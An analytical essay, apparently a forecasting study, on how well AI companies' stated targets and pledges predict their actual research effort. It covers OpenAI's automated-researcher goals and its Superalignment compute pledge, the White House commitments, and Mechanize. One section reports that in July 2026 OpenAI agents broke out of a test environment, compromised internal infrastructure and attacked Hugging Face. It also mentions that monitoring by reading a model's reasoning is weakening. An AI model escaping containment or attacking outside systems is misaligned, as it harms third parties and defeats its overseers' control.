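| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast improvement. But a month after OpenAI said it had an intern that could handle tasks of a few days, its agents, working without help, failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both statements can be true because the definition allows for human direction. Together they suggest that anyone who took "research intern" in 2025 to mean a system that could work unsupervised for days would be disappointed.

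Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Because success varies so much with the kind of work, the averages depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the agents' ability, and OpenAI cautions that the mix may have changed. The averages understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, but overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

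### More computing power or better agents

OpenAI links the record number of experiments per experimenter in August 2026 to the spread of Codex, but its supply of compute was growing too. If a team gets three times as many chips and its experiments stay the same size, each member can run three times as many experiments without help from agents. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026, which could by itself explain growth of that size.

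The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because an experiment needs both a researcher or agent with time to write it and chips to run it. Altman linked the two from the start when he tied the intern to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) reported the dates alongside the company's plan for $1.4 trillion of computing. A forecaster therefore cannot attribute the record number of experiments to the target while treating the growth in compute as background.

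It would be better to measure the research's output, and the November update includes one such measure, an internal version of an index Epoch AI uses to track AI models' capabilities. iXBT reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, during a period in which agents' running time rose elevenfold. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, and models released in 2026 partly reflect research done before the agents were very useful. Even so, a forecast that progress would rise in proportion to agent use would have been badly wrong so far.

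### When safety rules intervened

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's response is a rare example of what happens to research effort when something obstructs it.

On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it uses to run training, then brought it back with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and most of what Astra-class models still received was used to test the new safety and security measures.

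The restriction of 7 August, by contrast, mostly shifted chips between models. It applied only to Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their remaining allocation, while other models gained 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages cover only the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. They imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in those workloads before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

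So a rule that affected the shared training system reduced effort, at least for a few weeks, while a rule about one model mostly moved effort elsewhere. OpenAI similarly writes that compute under new controls will naturally find other uses within the research enterprise. The August rule may still have reduced how much researchers learned, since they had presumably given Astra those chips because they thought it was the best use for them. Nobody has measured that loss.

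Documented working time on safety and alignment also grew, by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at OpenAI. Some of this came from new hires and some from existing researchers who changed their work, and the growth picked up significantly after the July incident. No stated target called for that shift in August. The incident was more useful than the target for predicting what OpenAI's researchers would do that autumn.

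### What the 2028 system must do

Pachocki distinguishes the full researcher from the intern by how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions need to be. An intern tests an idea it is given, while a full researcher would get an instruction as broad as "solve alignment" and have to work out which ideas are worth testing. Kahn similarly describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions and conduct experiments with less human input. According to Heaven, Pachocki does not expect systems to be as smart as people in all ways by 2028 and does not think they need to be to transform research.

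Part of the difficulty is that error rates compound when a system chains tasks together, as Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, warned in Heaven's article. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 20-step project only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. I invented these rates to illustrate why a modest gain in reliability can produce a sudden gain in the length of project that an agent can finish. The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that agents cannot recover, because those that write code can run it, see that it fails and try again.

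Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate, because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported that in the spring Pachocki would trust AI with experiments that had once taken him a week to code, but not with complex design work. In the autumn, OpenAI's researchers still thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas were worth pursuing, though one told the company they were not at all confident that this would last.

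The 2028 target has already begun to change in the same way as the intern target did. In October 2025 OpenAI described a system that would complete large projects independently, but by September 2026 it described one that would work under human supervision. OpenAI added in November that its reporting should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement. There are good safety reasons for supervision, but the word can mean anything from a monthly meeting to approval of every experiment. Forecasters who want to score this target in 2028 should write down now which version they are predicting and how much supervision would mean the system had not met it.

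OpenAI might also choose to miss the date even if it could meet it. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on whether laboratories can trust their monitoring of AI systems, and he reports that OpenAI's main technique, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable. He thinks no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that this reads oddly beside OpenAI's figures from the same day, three days after the company released Astra. Kahn finds the argument circular, since Pachocki also says the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. The argument still makes the target conditional on whether monitoring can be trusted. The July pause was short, but it is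 some evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay soon after a serious incident.

### Anthropic's forecasts and its own measurements

Anthropic has made dated forecasts rather than promises to build something. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Because Anthropic develops AI, it can help make these forecasts come true.

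Amodei's forecast about code at least included a number, 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure, but Anthropic would probably have reported 90% if it had passed that level in May. Eight months after Amodei's outer deadline, Anthropic was therefore close to the level he had predicted, but it is about the most favourable case. As a forecast of all code everywhere, the prediction almost certainly missed its date.

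Amodei's forecast was still useful. Someone who believed it in March 2025 would have been some months too early, a much smaller mistake than dismissing it and expecting the share at Anthropic to stay below a third for years.

AI's share of the code also doesn't measure its share of the research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspects that this is too high as well.

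Its tests of research itself are more relevant to the comparison with OpenAI:

- **Speeding up training code.** Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- **An open research problem.** Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, in 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of compute.
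- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would do instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for its best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026.

The open research problem is the closest either company has come to demonstrating a system like OpenAI's 2028 researcher, because the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A clear score also suits agents, because they can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises it. The results from the 129 moments are less impressive than they seem, because Anthropic deliberately picked occasions when the human had chosen badly. They are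 useful for comparing successive models but are weak evidence on whether models have better judgement than researchers.

Anthropic concluded in June that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. OpenAI's researchers said much the same of their own agents in the autumn. The claim that humans are still better at choosing goals is more believable because two rivals both make it, and each has commercial reasons to exaggerate its AI's abilities.

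Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" still has a few months before its deadline. Anthropic's measurements from June cannot settle whether the forecast will come true, because they cover programming and AI research, while the forecast covers most disciplines. They do support the prediction that AI will be able to work alone for long periods. Anthropic expected in June that, if the trend of the previous two years continued, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within reach during 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. That would meet this part of the forecast at roughly the predicted time. There is no agreed test for the forecast's comparison with Nobel Prize winners, so if Anthropic announces that it was right, outsiders will have the same trouble checking as they had with OpenAI's intern.

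## OpenAI's pledge of compute for safety research, and the White House commitments

Promises of resources or conduct ought to be among the most reliable stated goals and the easiest to check, because a company can keep them simply by deciding to. It can choose to give a team the computing power it promised, for example, whereas it may fail to build an automated researcher despite trying hard.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That month, it also joined six other companies in making eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust.

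### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, by July 2027. It planned to do this by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an idea OpenAI retains in its current target for 2028.

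The announcement combined this dated target with a pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI set a demanding test for the target, which included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved, but set no test for whether it had met the pledge.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team did not know how much compute it was due. One of his sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

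The table shows how much this matters, using invented figures in which the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplies 100 units a year and the company's total then doubles annually. OpenAI's actual spending on computing has grown faster than that.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
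| 20% of the July 2023 stock each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| *All of OpenAI's compute* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | *1,500* | *100%* |

The words "to date" rule out the reading in the top row, which is how many people understood the pledge. Among the other readings, the total varies fourfold and the amount due in the first year varies twentyfold. The wording also leaves open whether "secured" compute includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

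OpenAI's stock of compute has grown far beyond its 2023 level. A later letter to the company from Senator Elizabeth Warren lists commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. The New Yorker estimated that the pledged 20% was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. At $1 billion, it would equal about a week of OpenAI's planned 2026 spending on compute. A company with no special interest in alignment could afford that, so the pledge is much weaker evidence of such an interest than "20%" suggests.

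### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 stock. The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage limited its ability to pursue more ambitious ideas.

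In May 2024, ten months into the planned four-year effort, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who lose a budget dispute may not describe it fairly. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources also probably hadn't coordinated their accounts, because they disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and lost his influence after Altman's return, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

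In April 2026, The New Yorker published figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Some of these four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may have fewer than ten independent sources between them.

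The team got one or two of the table's units in its first year. That is at most a tenth of what it was due if the pledge meant 20% each year, and at most two-fifths if it meant 5% a year. It would be enough only if OpenAI always meant to deliver nearly all the compute in the final year, which seems unlikely. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic. If that account is accurate, Murati had one of the larger readings of the pledge in mind, since hardly anyone would call 1% a year unrealistic.

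Leike also told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI kept the team's leaders for most of a year before losing them. That loss came too late, or was too small, to make the company keep its promise to the team.

### OpenAI's account of the pledge

In July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research, and what steps it was taking. The senators used the largest reading of the commitment, which the original wording rules out.

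OpenAI replied that it continued to uphold the promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the pledge in that reply as 20% of the company's computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and it did not say how much it had already allocated.

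The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI's point about the team, since it expected "many teams to contribute", although it described the Superalignment team as OpenAI's main bet. But OpenAI pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence, and said this was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet the pledge without doing any more research on superintelligence than it had already planned.

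OpenAI fell far short of what most people thought it had promised, but nobody can show that it broke the promise as written. On the most lenient reading, it has until July 2027 to keep the promise. Even then, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did unless OpenAI publishes how much compute it had in July 2023 and how much it has used for alignment since.

A forecaster in 2023 who expected the team to get a fifth of OpenAI's compute would have overestimated its share by a factor of ten to twenty. OpenAI's funders had already fallen short of the $1 billion they pledged in 2015, which was a good reason to discount the new pledge, although that shortfall reflected donors' behaviour rather than decisions by OpenAI's managers.

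### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies faced no penalty for breaking them. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. Using only what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, they gave the company a point for each indicator if there was sufficient evidence that it had done what the phrase described.

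The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score | How companies gained or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they covered every listed risk |
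| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 joined a US government consortium, but only two had agreements that gave the government access to their models |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Salesforce rewards such reports but does not specify that its AI systems qualify |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies without such models got full marks by default |
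| Publish capabilities, limitations and test results | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helps citizens to understand AI |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for companies' protection of weights, depending on how Palantir is scored, a data-analysis company that does not appear to develop frontier models. The average is 17% if Palantir scores zero and 23% if it gets full marks because the commitment doesn't apply to it. Half of Palantir's 14 points in the full table were given for commitments that don't apply, so small differences between companies in the middle of the ranking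 mean very little.

The indicators also left a lot to the scorers' judgement. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, before the whole group settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random at the average rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. Companies promised to "protect children", for example, without saying what would be enough. Meta got that point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

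### Why a zero does not mean a broken promise

A company scored zero on a commitment if the researchers could not find enough public evidence that it had kept it. The company may have kept the commitment without publishing anything about it, since only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish. The gap between what companies do and what they publish is widest for model weights, because describing defences in detail may help thieves get past them. The low average is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot tell how well most of these companies protect their weights, but weak evidence that the protection is poor.

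Points can also overstate what a company does. Anthropic earned one because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers could not inspect the programme using public documents. A company that publishes a lot about its practices will tend to outscore an equally careful one that publishes little.

Wang and colleagues' indicator for advancing AI safety research is also limited because it is yes-or-no. It can establish that a company does some safety research, but not how much, which a forecaster of research effort needs to know. OpenAI passed it by developing its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's conduct up to the end of 2024 earned the highest score of any company, although in that period it repeatedly refused compute to its Superalignment team and then closed the team.

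### Whether the commitments changed what companies did

Even complete information about what the companies did in 2024 would not show that the White House commitments caused it. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and did not score them before July 2023. Their automated searches covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so work from the six months before the first signing could earn points.

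The companies would almost certainly have done some of these things without the commitments. All 16 published their models' capabilities, for example, which is also how they advertise the models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report whether the commitments changed what they did.

The scores suggest that the type of company mattered more than the promise. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. But six of those seven are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better than those of the later signatories.

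All 16 companies made much the same promises, but their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum was a better predictor of a company's score than signing was. Signing might still have raised every company's score a little, but detecting that would require a comparison with similar companies that did not sign.

### Assessments from 2026

The closest recent counterpart to this study is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades look much worse than OpenAI's 83%, but the experts judged how good each company's practices were, while Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether those practices existed.

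Companies earn credit on some of the index's indicators for making promises, so the index is an imperfect measure of whether they keep them. Four companies without a published safety framework, including Mistral and Z.ai, still gained some credit in that category for signing safety commitments.

Mistral and Z.ai matter here because both had promised to publish such a framework at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. This promise is much easier to check than the White House commitments, because anyone can look for the document on a company's website. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A 60% compliance rate is poor for a promise that takes so little effort to keep.

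In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

Companies can also change their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the design of voluntary AI commitments as "failing" on four of six dimensions, and notes that companies revise these commitments unilaterally. Scoring a company only against its current policy will miss any promise it has removed.

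The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives some reasons to treat this conclusion with caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, several of its graders share its concerns, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. These points hardly weaken the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

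The index reports that it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights either, because they rarely disclose it. Three years after the White House commitments, outsiders still can't check the commitment on model weights, which had the lowest score.

### Baselines, schedules and reporting

OpenAI's pledge had no public baseline. Outsiders did not know how much compute the company had secured by July 2023, so they could not have calculated 20% of it even if they had agreed on what the 20% meant. The White House commitments also lacked a baseline, because nobody recorded what the companies were already doing when they signed.

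Neither promise set interim targets. If OpenAI had promised a minimum amount of compute each quarter, the Superalignment team could have shown within three months that it was not getting its share. Without that minimum, the company could reject every request for compute and still say it intended to deliver later.

No one had to report on progress either, apart from the White House commitment to publish information about models. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing the actions they took on each point. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, although the company writes that page itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index from November, now treats disclosure of how commitments are implemented as a separate indicator.

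Commercial contracts usually include all these details. Anthropic's agreement with Google specifies a minimum payment and the dates it covers, and Google will know if Anthropic doesn't pay. OpenAI could have written its pledge just as specifically, with a number of chip-hours, a minimum for each quarter, a definition of the research that counted and a date for publishing the results. That would have been a costly signal, and far better evidence that OpenAI would provide the chips. When a pledge lacks these details, a forecaster should assume that it commits the company only to the least that its wording requires.

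## The aim of automating all work, and the work that AI agents are built for

OpenAI's pledge at least specified which research would get the computing power. A company's aim of automating all work covers every occupation, so it doesn't show which jobs the company will try to automate first.

The clearest example is Mechanize, a start-up in San Francisco. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), announced in April 2025 that it would enable "the full automation of the economy". They estimated their market as total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. By 2026 the company was working almost entirely on one occupation, software engineering.

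### What Mechanize makes

All three founders came from Epoch AI, which Besiroglu had co-founded. Their company is very small relative to its aim. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reports that it had about 35 people and had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. American workers together earn that $9.1 million in about 16 seconds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) dates the funding round to April 2026.

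It would not pay the staff for long either. Mechanize advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers and at least $200,000 for everyone else, so a staff of 35 probably costs around $10 million a year. Unless the company's earlier backers put in much more, customers must be paying for most of its work, which gives them a lot of influence over what it does.

Those customers are AI laboratories. Mechanize sells them environments and does not train models itself. An environment is a simulated workplace where a laboratory's model attempts tasks and learns from its scores through reinforcement learning. It can include an email inbox, a chat program, a browser and a code editor. The Decoder reported that Besiroglu compared building environments to "creating a very boring video game".

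Each task has a prompt, enough time and space to build a complex solution, and a grader that gives the result a numerical score. At Mechanize, one engineer usually handles a task from start to finish and spends about a week on it, mostly making the grader fair and consistent. Automatic tests are reliable, but they require very prescriptive prompts. A second AI model can apply a looser written rubric, but it may score the same work differently each time. Engineers therefore use both.

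A model can fail a task even when the instructions are simple. In one of the company's examples, the model's instructions were to put its finished work on the project's main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and put the work on the copy's main branch. The grader checked only the original project and gave the work a score of zero.

### From the whole economy to one occupation

The scope of the work shrank quickly. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that, within a week of the launch, Besiroglu said the immediate focus was white-collar work because manual labour would need robots. By the end of May, the founders had published an essay on automating software engineering. The company's website now gives software engineering as its current focus and automating all valuable work as its long-term goal.

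Mechanize's job advertisements are better evidence than its website, because a company has to pay the people it hires. Two of the eight roles on its 2026 hiring page involve building the product. One is for software engineers to make tasks for coding agents, and the other is for a researcher to test models for misaligned behaviour. The other six are for running the company. If Mechanize were about to simulate legal work, it would presumably want lawyers to design the tasks, but the only lawyer it advertises for would handle its own immigration and compliance matters.

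Among the founders, Barnett estimated that full automation could take 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected 20 to 30. Counting from 2025, those ranges run from 2035 to 2055. Almost any choice of work in the first few years is compatible with a goal that far off, so the aim does not predict what the founders would work on first.

However, Barnett and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they would build simulated work environments, tests and training data, which Mechanize went on to sell. Without the aim, the product description gave a fairly accurate picture of the next year, apart from the occupation.

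The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* argues that the founders knew that announcing such a large aim so bluntly would win them attention. It also brought them abuse, and the head of PauseAI US, a campaign group, called Besiroglu a traitor. The abuse is little evidence that the aim was sincere, because founders who made the same announcement but privately cared only about coding tools would have faced it too.

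In August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. It had completed the deal by September, according to a report on the Chinese news portal 新浪网, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu and more than ten engineers moved to Google DeepMind, where they mainly do mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning. Google wanted them because its recent models had lagged at programming.

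Mechanize still exists, under a new chief executive, but some of the people who had the broadest aim in the industry have left. Sixteen months after announcing that they would automate the economy, they were helping one company to catch up on code. Following Mechanize therefore no longer shows what those people are working on.

### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

Mechanize could be unusual, so a better test is whether research on all AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) is divided among kinds of work in proportion to how much of each people do.

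In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which researchers test agents, with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each job. The benchmarks contained 72,342 tasks. Since many were near-repeats, they drew a sample of 10,288 and had a language model match each task to skills and to one or more fields of work. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement with the model was about 90%.

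The benchmarks cluster heavily in what the database calls computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Other fields get very little, including some where people do most of their work on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

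Agents get little practice at plumbing, which is unsurprising because they have no bodies. They also get little practice at management, even though it is highly digital and highly paid.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in skills. Benchmark tasks mostly involve getting information and working with computers. These skills make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the skill matters in it. Very few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do.

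How lopsided this is depends on how one counts. The list of benchmarks includes eight for software engineering, and a rough calculation can set their share against the 7.6% of workers in computer and mathematical jobs:

| Way of counting | Software engineering's share | Compared with 7.6% of employment |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 34% | 4.5 times |
| All tasks except those in ColBench | 8.6% | 1.1 times |
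| Tasks in the sample | 25% | 3.3 times |
| Number of benchmarks | 19% | 2.4 times |

The figure in the top row is too high because a single benchmark, ColBench, contributes 20,020 automatically generated tasks, more than four-fifths of the software total. Deleting it overcorrects, because two other huge benchmarks, one of online shopping and one of routine office tasks, then supply over half of the remaining tasks. The sample is the fairest basis, since it was designed to trim repetition, and it suggests that software's share of tasks is about three times its share of employment. The true figure for computing may be higher, because some of the science and general office benchmarks also involve programming. The ratio would be lower if measured against wages, since programmers earn more than most people.

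These shares don't measure money or computing power. GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, has only 220 tasks but covers more fields of work than almost any other benchmark on the list, and each task probably took far more expert labour than a ColBench task. A survey of published benchmarks also misses the private environments that laboratories train on, such as those from Mechanize. If those environments covered a very different mix of work, the published benchmarks would be a poor guide to total effort.

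### Start-ups, research papers and what workers want

Start-ups and academic papers also show where the effort goes. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. The researchers asked them to consider whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their job, then to rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do the task completely. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do the tasks.

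Workers gave 46.1% of the tasks an average rating above the midpoint. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks got such a rating.

Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks that their products addressed. Of these matches, 41.0% involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate, which the researchers call a critical mismatch. However, if "little wish" means a rating at or below the midpoint, about 54% of all tasks qualify, so start-ups choosing tasks at random would have produced a higher share. The average number of companies per task also did not differ significantly between wanted and unwanted tasks. Start-ups therefore seem to take little notice of workers' wishes, rather than act against them, as one would expect if employers,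 not their staff, choose which agents to buy.

The choice of occupation is far less random. The five occupations that matched the most start-ups were managers of computer systems, programmers, systems engineers, software testers and business intelligence analysts. Research papers on agents leaned more towards tasks that workers wanted automated and that AI could not yet do well, but they too focused on computing, the researchers' own field. The three most-studied tasks, each with more than 1,100 papers, all belonged to computer scientists or programmers.

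This survey ended in May 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then, so the experts' ratings of what AI could do are out of date. The matches for start-ups are only as accurate as the descriptions on Y Combinator's website. Still, the counts of companies and benchmark tasks both show a focus on software, even though they measure different things.

### Why effort gathers in software

Software has an unusual combination of advantages, and the most important is probably that a computer can check the work. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) explain that an agent's change is easy to grade when it only has to pass a good set of existing tests. It is much harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who is not quite sure what they want. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt,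 and a model may make very many attempts, so training is very expensive in a field where each score takes an hour of an expert's time. Wang and colleagues also conclude that benchmark designers are guided more by methodological convenience than by employment or economic value.

Data matters too, because in reinforcement learning a model that fails every attempt gets no reward and learns nothing about what to do differently. Erdil and colleagues therefore expect training for any occupation to begin with records of professionals doing the job, and to move on to simulated practice once the model succeeds some of the time. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, often with its tests and a history of every change. There is no comparable public archive of managers' decisions or lawyers' negotiations, and much of the existing record is confidential.

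eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight* describes software as a test of whether companies will pay for agents' work. AI laboratories employ many programmers, so they can try a coding agent on their own staff before selling it. Google's interest in Mechanize, a start-up of 35 people, is a strong sign of demand.

Effort goes to work that someone will pay to automate and that a machine can also score. Demand alone would have made management one of the main targets, since it is a large, well-paid and highly digital field. But it gets only 1.4% of benchmark examples, probably because it is so hard to say what the right decision was, and finding out sometimes takes years.

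If this explanation is right, effort should spread to other fields as grading becomes easier in them, starting with office work that leaves a checkable result such as a completed spreadsheet. There are signs of this in 2026. Sacra's *Fleet* estimates that the annualised revenue of Fleet, which sells laboratories simulated copies of programs like Excel and Salesforce, rose from $1 million in 2025 to $60 million in April 2026. The later figure is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four, so one good quarter could inflate it, but growth on that scale would be hard to explain without real demand.

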